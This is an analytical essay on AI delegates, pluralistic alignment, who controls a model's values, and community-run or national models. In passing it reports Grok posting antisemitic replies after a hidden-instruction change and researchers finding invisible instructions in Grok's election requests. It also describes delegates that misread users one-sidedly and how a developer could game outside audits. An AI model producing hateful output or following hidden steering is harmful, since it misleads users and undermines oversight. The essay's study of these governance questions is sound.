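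Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the most realistic of these experiments, because the agents traded real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for under ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then bargained with the others for a week on a $100 budget, without asking the employee to approve anything. In the version of the market that the employees honoured, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

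The company also ran three other versions in parallel. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

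People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair to both sides, and people with Opus gave 4.05. Of the 28 participants who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its success. Anthropic calls this a pilot with self-selected participants, who were colleagues trading small items. In a market with strangers and companies, the gap between agents might be wider or easier to notice.

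### What AI delegates could restore

Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates among their possible remedies but don't offer a design. The appeal of delegates is that they could follow decisions people don't have time to read. Suppose a city publishes 400 decisions a year and each takes half an hour to read. A resident would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, to read them all. A delegate could read everything, show her the five decisions that affect her street, and file an objection before the deadline.

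Delegates could therefore restore part of people's explicit control, such as voting and complaining. They can't restore implicit control, because arguing well for a worker's wage doesn't make the employer need the worker. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that making it easier for citizens to influence the state is enough, since a state that follows its citizens' wishes more closely is more exposed to whatever shapes those wishes. If chatbots have already shifted opinion on housing by eight points, faithful delegates will reflect that shift in the vote.

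When delegates vote for many people, errors that favour one side matter more than errors spread evenly. Suppose 52 percent of 10,000 residents support a proposal and a delegate votes for each of them. If the delegates misread 10 percent of people on each side, support falls to 51.6 percent and the proposal still passes. If they misread 10 percent of supporters but only 5 percent of opponents, support falls to 49.2 percent and it fails. The trustees in the MIT experiment made one-sided errors, towards their own defaults.

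A resident can hardly detect such a lean by herself. If she casts 30 votes of her own and finds that her delegate would have voted the same way in 27, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent. An auditor who collects the same comparison from several hundred volunteers can see which way the errors lean and whether they mostly affect one group. The audit has to use people's own votes, because a delegate's account of what its user wants can't show whether the delegate is accurate.

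The marketplace results suggest that people with worse delegates will lose out without knowing it. Someone who sold ten items and bought ten through the weaker model would have been about $51 worse off, on goods worth some $400. Someone who lost out in a negotiation over rent or a planning objection would be no more likely to notice. A city could make quality equal by giving everyone the same delegate, but then one fault would misrepresent everyone at once. Requiring several suppliers to meet a minimum standard is probably a better compromise, though the rich could still pay for better delegates.

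Equality also requires that nobody has more than one voting delegate. Conitzer and colleagues discuss *false-name-proofness*, the property that nobody gains by taking part under several identities. This property hardly matters at a public meeting where people raise their hands, but it matters more with delegates because they are easy to copy.

Delegates could also be at a disadvantage because of how people treat them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) cites an experiment in which 3,552 people played economic games, such as dividing money or deciding whether to cooperate. Participants showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew the other player was a language model. A resident who sends a delegate to bargain with her neighbours may get a worse offer than if she had gone herself.

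**The right to withdraw.** Stopping a delegate does little good if its decisions already bind its user. In Project Deal, an Anthropic experiment that ran without human approval, one man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic says real deployments shouldn't run that way. A city could hold each delegate's vote for two weeks so that the resident can change it. That would slow decisions down, and competition will push cities and firms to shorten the delay. Residents also need a way to take part without a delegate. If the council cuts its consultation period from six weeks to two days because delegates read quickly, residents who give up their delegates lose their say.

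An auditor can test the right to dismiss a delegate by having volunteers dismiss theirs the day before a vote. She should check that the dismissed delegates' votes don't count, that the volunteers can still vote themselves, and that the council's software has stopped using their stored preferences.

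## Who can change a model's values

A resident who can dismiss her delegate still has no say over the model behind it. If the developer changes how the model handles a subject, every delegate and chatbot that runs on the model changes too. Anyone judging a pluralistic model should therefore ask what would keep it pluralistic if its developer no longer wanted it to be.

One danger is value lock-in. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Rachel Freedman of the University of California, Berkeley, imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI began as a field, had built an AI with the values of their time, and that people had used it as widely as they now use language models. The system would have held later generations to views that most of them reject. The opposite danger is a model whose values change easily, but only when its developer decides. A rule that stops the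 developer from altering a model may also stop everybody else, so a safeguard against one danger can worsen the other.

### Five levers

Suppose the city rents the housing chatbot's model from a supplier, and the chatbot tells residents about waiting time, urgent need and lotteries. The supplier has five ways to make the chatbot stop mentioning lotteries.

A developer can rewrite its specification, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic calls its specification a "constitution". The company rewrote it in January 2026 because Claude struggled to apply the 2023 version to new situations, SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026).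 *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

Both companies publish these documents, so outsiders can see a change. OpenAI also writes the Spec up to about three months ahead of what its models do, which can give some warning. OpenAI says public feedback has led to many changes, but its staff decide. A rewrite can widen the range of views as well as narrow it. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* describes one that allowed models to discuss controversial topics as long as they avoided concrete harm.

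The supplier can also change the training data or the raters. If 60 of 100 raters prefer a cautious answer and 40 prefer a permissive one, replacing 11 of the 60 with people who prefer the permissive answer gives it a majority of 51 to 49. A reward model trained on the new ratings will rank the permissive answer higher, while the specification stays the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) favours written constitutions partly because the public can understand and debate them more easily than the choices of crowdworkers. Bao and colleagues add that training at scale depends on concentrated computing power and data, so dominant organisations have disproportionate influence over the preferences that models learn.

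Hidden instructions are text that software adds to a conversation without showing it to the user. Both the supplier and the housing office, which runs the chatbot, can write them. OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover a chatbot that a city builds on an OpenAI model.

An update replaces the model, or the software around it, for everybody who uses the service. An office may be able to stay on the old version, but only as long as the supplier offers it. The supplier also controls access, and can close an account, raise the price or reserve some abilities for certain customers.

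| Lever | Who can use it | Usual notice to residents | Usual appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Developer | Public, if the developer publishes the text | Feedback, which staff can reject |
| Training data and raters | Developer and its contractors | None | None |
| Hidden instructions | Developer and operator | None, unless they publish the text | Complaint to the operator |
| Updates | Developer | Sometimes a release note | Keeping the old version for a time |
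| Access | Developer, operator or government | Depends on the contract or law | Courts, for people with a contract or legal right |

Outsiders can follow the specification most easily, but the other levers can change a chatbot's answers while its text stays the same.

### Abrupt changes in deployed models

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an xAI update began adding old instructions to the version of Grok that replies to posts on X. They included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and directions to match the tone of the post it was answering and keep its replies engaging. Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off. The company tested the instructions, traced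 the behaviour to three passages, removed the old code, apologised and published Grok's new instructions.

An opinion piece, MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, cites an NBC News comparison of Grok's answers about Jewish people in Hollywood before and after an update. Grok first criticised "antisemitic myths" and later repeated claims of that kind. xAI had already published some of Grok's instructions, including one to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. But the passages that xAI blamed came from the old code, so the published instructions would have given readers an incomplete picture.

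xAI called the change unintended, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would deliberately impose its politics in this way. It is better evidence of how little it takes, since three passages changed a deployed chatbot's political behaviour overnight. The public noticed quickly because the replies were extreme. A slight lean, such as the one that Tsirtsis and colleagues traced to a single sentence in another Grok feature, could last much longer.

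The text a model reads can matter as much as its instructions. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo reported a test in which two models had to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's account, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

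Grok's searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide for 39 percent of answers. Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers found extra, invisible instructions in some of Grok's requests. A developer could therefore change a model's recommendations by changing its search tool, without retraining the model. The study tested each model at only one point in time, so it doesn't show that either company changed anything. OpenAI objected that the researchers used a developer interface and that the results don't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. These accounts of the test are also second-hand, and the test did not allow a pluralistic answer.

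Governments can intervene by restricting access to a model. After Anthropic refused demands from the Pentagon, President Trump said he planned to order a federal ban on its AI, according to a headline in Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, says that US Central Command was still using Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification when the United States struck Iran in March 2026. Claude kept processing targets after the ban because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. The article credits Anthropic with resisting, but argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI helps choose bombing targets, so that the decision doesn't depend on one chief executive's resolve. The case also gives reason to doubt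 that an institution can withdraw a model whenever it likes.

### Does pluralism protect against a change of mind?

Pluralistic alignment plausibly guards against lock-in. A chatbot that mentions lotteries as well as waiting time keeps residents aware of both, so those who later come to favour lotteries don't have to discover the idea themselves.

Pluralism can also make a change measurable. If a developer names the views its model presents, or the population it matches, outsiders can test the model before and after each update. Suppose the chatbot mentions lotteries in 90 percent of its answers before an update and 70 percent afterwards. A tester would usually detect the difference with about 60 answers from each version. But she needs to have saved answers from the old version, because the supplier may have withdrawn it by the time she becomes suspicious. If she compares 40 subjects at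 the usual 5 percent significance threshold, she should also expect about two false alarms when nothing has changed.

The case against relying on pluralistic alignment is that the developer who trains it into a model can remove it with one update. Training one model to present many views doesn't oblige a company to train the next one that way. Steerable pluralism may even make the reversal easier, because a model that can adopt any viewpoint on request can also be given a hidden instruction to adopt a single viewpoint for everybody.

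A developer's own tests give limited protection. OpenAI has released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that test how well its models follow its Model Spec. If the company deleted a commitment from the Spec and revised the tests to match, a model that broke the old commitment could still pass. A test for lock-in needs a standard that the developer can't edit, such as a set of questions and saved answers held by a university.

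### How much power public exercises have given people

Developers have begun to ask the public about their models' values. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scale, the Democracy Levels, that measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The scale was inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does | What the organisation can still do |
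|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Decide alone |
| L1 | Gives advice when the organisation asks for it | Interpret or reject the advice |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision that takes effect by default | Amend or veto it under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | Set it aside only if an agreed process finds it infeasible |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions and makes a binding decision | Choose those conditions beforehand |
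| L5 | Also decides when and how public processes take place | Nothing on its own within that area |

The level doesn't measure the quality of the process. Ovadya and colleagues assess that separately, by asking, for example, whether participants represent the population, know enough about the subject and have time to deliberate. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. Its broader policy opinions are only advice, so they are at L1. A claim about a level therefore has to specify which decisions it covers, because a developer could hold a binding vote on its chatbot's tone and still decide every political question itself.

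Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collaborated on the project, using a method called constitutional AI, in which a model chooses between answers by following written principles, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace some of the human ratings in training.

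The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had some familiarity with generative AI. On a version of Polis, participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and irrelevant ones, including a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model could not do.

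Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

They chose a cut-off of 0.723 because it produced 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution contained. If both groups agree equally, a statement needs about 85 percent support in each to pass. Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. A statement with 95 percent support in A and 70 percent in B has 87.5 percent support overall, but it scores 0.665 and fails. A statement with 88 percent support in A and 86 percent in B has almost the same overall support, but it scores 0.757 and passes.

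This scoring is closer to consensus, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule. Either group can block a principle, regardless of its size, so the constitution leaves out the questions on which the two groups disagree most.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their concepts. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it did about as well as the other on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. But its answers to opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans in every political group. The researchers think the model matched less well because it declined to give an opinion more often, which fits the public's request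 for impartiality. Giving people more say over the rules therefore slightly reduced distributional pluralism.

Anthropic did not have to adopt any of the results. The public's constitution shaped only a research model, though Ovadya and colleagues report that the company later used one clause from it to train a deployed model. They place the exercise at L1, and say it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing the results and for accepting or rejecting them.

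OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English and about a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the ideal answer. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A version of GPT-5 ranked the same answers by following the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

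To turn the disagreements into proposals, OpenAI used a model to generate new wording and test whether that wording brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. A researcher also read the responses and drafted changes by hand. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, taking into account safety policy, planned product changes and risks such as mass manipulation. It adopted some for the next version of the Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. It said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-ranking rules. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

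This is L1 by the definitions of Ovadya and colleagues. OpenAI decided when to consult people and what to ask them, and its reviewers decided what to do with the answers. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Like the American exercise, this one produced a single set of defaults for everybody, though OpenAI suggests that future work could define several.

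In March 2026, OpenAI still described final approval of the Spec as a staff decision. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 credits employees, external reviewers and several Claude models. Anthropic wrote the constitution at L0 unless a public process also informed it.

Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing over a decision is stronger when the decision affects third parties, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Allocating flats meets all three conditions. They also warn that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative. OpenAI's participants judged each behaviour separately, without weighing one principle against another, so making their answers binding would have been risky.

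### Replacing the jury and keeping the model

Freedman argues that if developers have to repeat large-scale data collection and training whenever public values shift, they will postpone updating their models or skip it. Her method, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, reuses the expensive part of this work and has three stages.

1. The developer collects comparisons from many people and learns a small set of *reward bases*, which are shared dimensions along which their judgments vary. It represents each person by a short list of weights on these bases. If the bases were concern for need and respect for the queue, someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give 0.4 points to an answer that rates 1 on need and −1 on the queue (0.7 − 0.3).
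2. When a question comes in, the model drafts several answers. A jury of these simulated people ranks them, and a voting rule picks the answer that the user sees.
3. Later, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the bases, calculates weights for the newcomers and adds them to the pool of jurors.

The developer can also drop jurors drawn in earlier years. Freedman proves that the gap between the jury and the current population is at most the sum of three errors: the error in estimating each juror's weights, the error from using a limited number of jurors, and the error from keeping jurors drawn in earlier years. If values shift by at most δ a year and the jury covers the last ω years, the third error is at most (ω − 1)δ/2, or two years' change for a five-year period and four for a nine-year period. A shorter period keeps the jury more current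 but leaves fewer jurors.

To test the method, Freedman simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose moral priorities she set by hand. The estimated weights matched the simulated people's ranking of pairs of answers 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries of 30 then chose among ten answers to each of three questions, on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on which answer won most often in seven of nine cases.

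Mixed juries were much more sensitive to the voting rule. On gender equality and marriage, the answer that the 16th-century jury preferred won most often under plurality voting and instant runoff. The 20th-century jury's answer won most often under the Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts how many other answers each one beats in a head-to-head majority vote. The results also depended on which jurors were drawn. On marriage, the most frequent winner under instant runoff won with only 41 percent of the juries.

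These results illustrate how the method works, but they are weak evidence of how well it would track a real population. The people were artificial, and their values varied only along the six moral dimensions that the method used as its bases. Real people might develop a concern that fits none of these bases. New jurors couldn't express it, and the proof wouldn't count the resulting error because it compares people only along the existing bases.

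Freedman describes the jury's composition, the candidate answers and the voting rule as controls that operators can adjust. This openness makes the system easier to audit, since anyone with the records can see how each juror ranked the answers. But an operator could also fill the jury with 16th-century traditionalists, or stop the model from drafting any answer that mentions a lottery. Freedman warns that choices like these can give an appearance of democratic legitimacy when they are made without enough transparency or public input. The method can't be placed on the Democracy Levels until someone decides who controls these settings. If the supplier controls them, it can still reject whatever the jury was designed to protect.

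### Comparing the safeguards

**Competing developers** let dissatisfied users switch models. Grok and GPT differed in the election test, and xAI has promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI. But a choice between models that each lean one way is no substitute for a model that presents several views. Switching can also take too long. If the city needs nine months to choose a new supplier and the housing vote is in six weeks, a rival's better model won't help.

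Outsiders can learn what a developer intends from its published specification, and what it used to intend from a public history of changes. This helps a newspaper or a customer complain about a specific broken promise. However, OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training may lag behind the text and can accidentally teach contrary behaviour. The Spec also covers only the model, not other parts of the product such as memory and monitoring.

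**Outside audits** can detect a change whatever its cause, but their results depend on the questions auditors ask. OpenAI told Fox News that its own tests, which include real traffic, found detectable political bias in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses. In Convovo's test, a different OpenAI model chose one party 97 percent of the time. Both figures could be accurate, because few ordinary conversations require a model to name a single candidate. Auditors should test both ordinary questions and forced choices, and keep some questions secret so that a developer can't preserve the tested answers while changing the rest.

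**Legal duties** can compel a developer to act, which the other three can't do alone. They also carry the greatest risk of lock-in, since a government can write its own values into the rules, as China's has done. Procedural duties leave less room for this. A law could require advance notice of major changes, publication of hidden instructions and a route of appeal, without dictating what the model says about housing.

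| Safeguard | Can it reveal a change? | Can it reverse one? |
|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | Yes, if people compare models | Only for users who can switch |
| Published specification | Only changes to the text | No |
| Outside audit | Yes, with saved answers from before | Only if somebody must act on the findings |
| Legal duties | Yes, if they require notice and records | Yes, if a court or regulator enforces them |

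A city can put similar duties in its contract without waiting for a law. The contract could require the supplier to give 60 days' notice of an update and keep the old version running for a year. During the notice period, an independent tester would ask both versions the same fixed questions. If the new version dropped a view on the city's list, the office could refuse the update, and residents could appeal if the office accepted it. The contract would need an exception for urgent security repairs, which the supplier would report afterwards.

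The contract should also keep the list from becoming permanent. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a binding decision can last for a fixed term, such as two years. At the end of each term, the city could convene a randomly selected panel of residents to confirm or replace the list, and require the office to adopt the panel's version.

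## Community-run and national language models

A contract can require a supplier to keep an old version running, but the supplier still owns the model. A city, a language community or a country could instead run its own model. Pluralism would then come from many models with different owners, and no single model would have to represent everyone. Supporters of national models often call them "sovereign", meaning that a country can build or run them without another country's permission.

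An organisation may put its name on a chatbot whose answers come from a rented model on a foreign company's computers. Anyone who wants to know whether ownership gives control should check five things separately:

- Data: does the owner know which texts and whose ratings the model learned from, and can it add or remove material?
- Weights, the numbers that a model learns in training: does the owner have a copy that nobody else can delete or alter?
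- Computing power: can the owner run the model on machines it controls, and could it train a new version?
- Updates: does the owner decide when the model changes, and can it make improvements without outside help?
- Deployment: does the owner decide where people use the model, and can it decide against using it at all?

A community group that downloads a model's weights may still depend on a company for the hardware to run it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, so it generally needs several graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run AI models. A group that can't afford them has to rent them, and the company that rents them out can cut the group off. But the group can move to another host because it has its own copy of the weights.

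### Four models and the checklist

The Swiss federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text in languages other than English, and then trained it to converse using data in 149 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). It may therefore be able to hold a conversation in far fewer than 1,811 languages.

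The developers published the weights, the training code and the scripts that prepare the data. The training data excludes web pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers by January 2025, even when a copy from before the block was available. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an assessment of the official summary of the training data, rates the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency and 84 for usefulness, but gives its general information only 48 for clarity.

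The Swiss National AI Institute, which the two universities created, runs the wider programme behind Apertus. According to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*, the programme started with over 10 million GPU hours and has 20 million francs from the ETH Domain, the federal group of universities and research institutes. Ten million hours would keep 4,096 GPUs, the most the developers used at once for Apertus, busy for about 100 days. Offering the model to the public takes additional computing time. *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports that its publisher, Public AI, which offers Apertus internationally, set aside over 115,000 GPU hours for the model in more than five countries.

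The canton of Ticino, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, uses Apertus to translate confidential documents in its own data centre. A local company, Artificialy, adapted the small version of the model. The earlier translation tool used Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, which publishes the weights but not the full training data. In EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026), an official says the openness of Apertus's data was an important reason for the change. On Artificialy's benchmark, the small model scored 90 percent before adaptation and 94 percent afterwards, compared with 92 percent for the large Apertus and 91.4 percent for Meta's Llama Scout. Artificialy was testing its own tool, so the canton's trial with about 100 employees should be better evidence.

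AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. One version adapts the Swiss model Apertus. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that AI Singapore chose Apertus partly because researchers can find out exactly what data it was trained on. AI Singapore has also adapted other models, so it doesn't depend on the Swiss team alone.

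Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built a speech recognition system for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed. The system is much smaller than a chatbot. The broadcaster keeps the recordings out of open datasets and licenses them under the principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, so others need its permission to use them.

| | Apertus | Ticino's translation tool | SEA-LION version based on Apertus | Te Hiku's speech recognition |
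|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers chose and documented it | Canton keeps its documents in-house but did not choose the base data | AI Singapore can inspect the base data but did not choose it | Broadcaster holds the recordings |
| Weights | Developers have them, and so can anyone else | Canton runs a copy on site | AI Singapore has a copy | Broadcaster holds them |
| Computing power | Enough to train new versions | Enough to run the tool | Enough to adapt a model | Enough for a small speech model |
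| Updates | Developers decide | Canton relies on Artificialy and the Swiss developers | AI Singapore needs others for a new base, but can switch | Broadcaster decides |
| Deployment | Anyone may deploy it | Canton decides | AI Singapore decides for its own version | Broadcaster decides |

Apertus and Te Hiku differ most in the last row of the table. Apertus has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so its developers can't stop a company from using it in ways they dislike. Te Hiku keeps that power by withholding its material, but this means fewer outsiders can inspect or improve it. A community that mainly fears others will exploit its language may prefer Te Hiku's approach, while a public university that wants everyone to check its work has good reason to prefer Apertus's.

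All four also depend on imported chips. In January 2025 the US government issued export rules that would have limited Swiss purchases of advanced AI chips, and it withdrew them that May. Even a country that owns its supercomputer can therefore need a foreign government's permission to replace it.

### Modular Pluralism

Most communities can't train a large model, but they may be able to train a small one. In 2024, Shangbin Feng and colleagues proposed *Modular Pluralism*, which combines a general model with several small community models, each trained on texts from one group or perspective.

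The three forms of pluralism use the community models differently. For an Overton answer, every community model comments on the question and a further model merges the comments into one response. For a steerable answer, the general model picks the comment that best fits the requested perspective and builds on it. For a distributional answer, the general model estimates how likely each answer is given each community's comment, then averages the results, weighted by each community's share of the population. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues value the method in *Positive Alignment* (2026) because a new community can add its model without anyone retraining the general one.

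A community that owns its small model doesn't control the combined answer. Suppose a city's housing chatbot uses comments from models run by a tenants' union, a pensioners' association and a disability organisation, and the city gives them shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent. The chatbot favours giving flats to urgent cases first in 30 percent of its answers with the union's comment, 50 percent with the pensioners' and 90 percent with the disability organisation's. The weighted average is 48 percent. If the city changes the shares to 40, 30 and 30, the average rises to 54 percent, so the chatbot now favours urgent cases more often than not, although none of the community models has changed.

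Whoever operates the general model also decides which communities may join and how the summary treats their comments. A tester can check a community's influence by replacing its comment with a distinctive one, such as a proposal to allocate flats by lottery, and counting how many summaries mention the lottery. If only 5 of 100 do, the community has hardly any influence, even though it has its own model.

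The method is also slower, since an Overton answer from six communities needs at least seven model runs. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* criticises this complexity and reports that a single small model trained to give several perspectives did 19.1 percent better in relative terms. That result comes from the researchers' own test, which used a largely machine-written list of perspectives. The test measured only the answers, not how much control each community keeps. In a modular system, a community can withdraw or correct its own model, but it can't take its contribution back out of a single trained model.

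### One centre or many

Modular Pluralism still has a single central operator. In May 2026, Laukkonen and colleagues, who include employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, compared two ways of organising the whole field. In a centralised system, the institution that trains a model builds in one set of values before anybody else can adapt it. Laukkonen and colleagues call this a "values chokepoint" because all later adaptations start from the same place. In a *polycentric* system, different institutions shape different base models, and schools, charities, professional bodies or online communities adapt them further. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity and use it with a general model.

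Laukkonen and colleagues argue that some central control can work for safety rules but not for ideas of a good life, because the relevant knowledge is local and people disagree about the trade-offs. They also want groups to be able to copy a model, change it and leave, so that no group has to win a fight over one shared set of values. They acknowledge that such a system might break into groups whose models can't communicate, and suggest common technical protocols to prevent this. They compare this system with central control using an argument and a diagram, without testing either, and note that few institutional arrangements for alignment have been tried at scale.

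*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* contains some mathematics that helps with the comparison. It describes a model that adapts to its user's values V but is also pulled towards a fixed set of values C that the developer chose. If λ is the strength of the adaptation and w the strength of the pull, the model settles at

M = (λV + wC) / (λ + w).

Users' values then drift towards the model's, and therefore towards C. Suppose two residents are at 20 and 80 on some scale, the developer's values are at 50, λ is 3 and w is 1. Their assistants settle at 27.5 and 72.5, which pulls both residents towards the middle.

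The paper leaves governance with many centres to later work, but its formula can be extended to two. If one community's model has its fixed values at 30 and another's at 70, the same two residents, at 20 and 80, get assistants at 22.5 and 77.5. Each assistant is now 2.5 points away from its user, instead of 7.5 with a single centre. But if the resident at 80 lives in the community whose model is centred on 30, her assistant is at 67.5, which is 12.5 points away. Having many centres reduces the pull on people who are close to their own community's values but can increase it on dissenters, so individual dissenters need to be able to choose another community's model.

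Communities could also share the training itself. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) describes a version of Direct Preference Optimization with no central server. Each participant updates its own copy of a model on its own preference data, then mixes that copy with its neighbours' copies. Raters' judgments can stay with the community that collected them, and an attacker has no single place to corrupt the process. The paper argues that central pipelines give too much weight to English-speaking, Western and high-income people, but it does not claim that distributed training is easier. Repeated mixing tends to make the copies alike, so communities that mix heavily may end up with one average model that doesn't preserve their differences. Whoever sets the mixing proportions should have to explain them to the participants.

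### Whose model is a national model?

A national model can free a government from dependence on foreign companies without giving its citizens any more influence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. A national model may be aligned enough for the ministry that pays for it but not for the country's citizens.

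Government content rules such as China's illustrate this risk, and they also make local benchmarks harder to interpret. Laukkonen and colleagues cite Chinese researchers who built culturally specific tests of values to help developers comply with the rules. A high score on such a test may mean that a model reflects a culture, or only that it repeats what the state requires. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that governments can reasonably set specifications for some public services if the objectives are public, somebody is accountable for them and users have a real choice.

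Apertus does well on openness. Its developers published its training methods and the Swiss AI Charter, a statement of principles for the model. A canton or newspaper that objects to the principles can adapt its own copy of the model. But the universities decide what goes into the official version, and residents can influence them only indirectly, through politics and public funding.

Since September 2026, people who use Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton, have been able to volunteer feedback to help improve Apertus, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). This gives the developers some of the everyday data that large companies have in abundance. But customers who choose a private assistant and then agree to share their chats are unlikely to resemble the Swiss population. Sharing a chat is also a form of consultation,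 since the developers don't have to act on it.

A tester can look for favouritism by asking a national model about comparable scandals at home and abroad. If it refuses or evades 30 of 100 questions about its own government and 10 of 100 about foreign ones, a gap that large would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The tester should choose the scandals carefully, because a model may also be more cautious about the cases it knows best.

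### When a faithful model replaces people

A model can serve a community's language well and still take over the work that kept people fluent in it. Suppose 30 people earn a living by translating official documents into a small language. The community trains its own model, which does 90 percent of the work, and keeps three translators to check it. The community saves money and the documents read well. But few young people have a professional reason to master the language, and most of the new text available to train the next model was written by the last one. Eventually there may be too few experts to notice the models' mistakes.

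Kulveit and colleagues' account of implicit control applies here because the institutions that publish the documents no longer need the translators, even if the model is locally owned. Ziems and colleagues treat deskilling as an open question, and it isn't inevitable. If cheap translation led the community to publish ten times as much and people still did a tenth of the work, all 30 translators would keep their jobs.

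Ticino's tool probably displaces little human work so far. Employees could already use online translators such as DeepL if they first removed personal details, sometimes by hand, so the new tool mainly replaces other software and the chore of removing those details. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the Basel news outlet Bajour also uses a locally hosted copy of Apertus to prepare local political news for its daily newsletter. If the time saved lets reporters attend more council meetings, residents will learn more about local politics, but if the outlet cuts reporters instead, they will get a fluent summary of whatever the council chose to publish.

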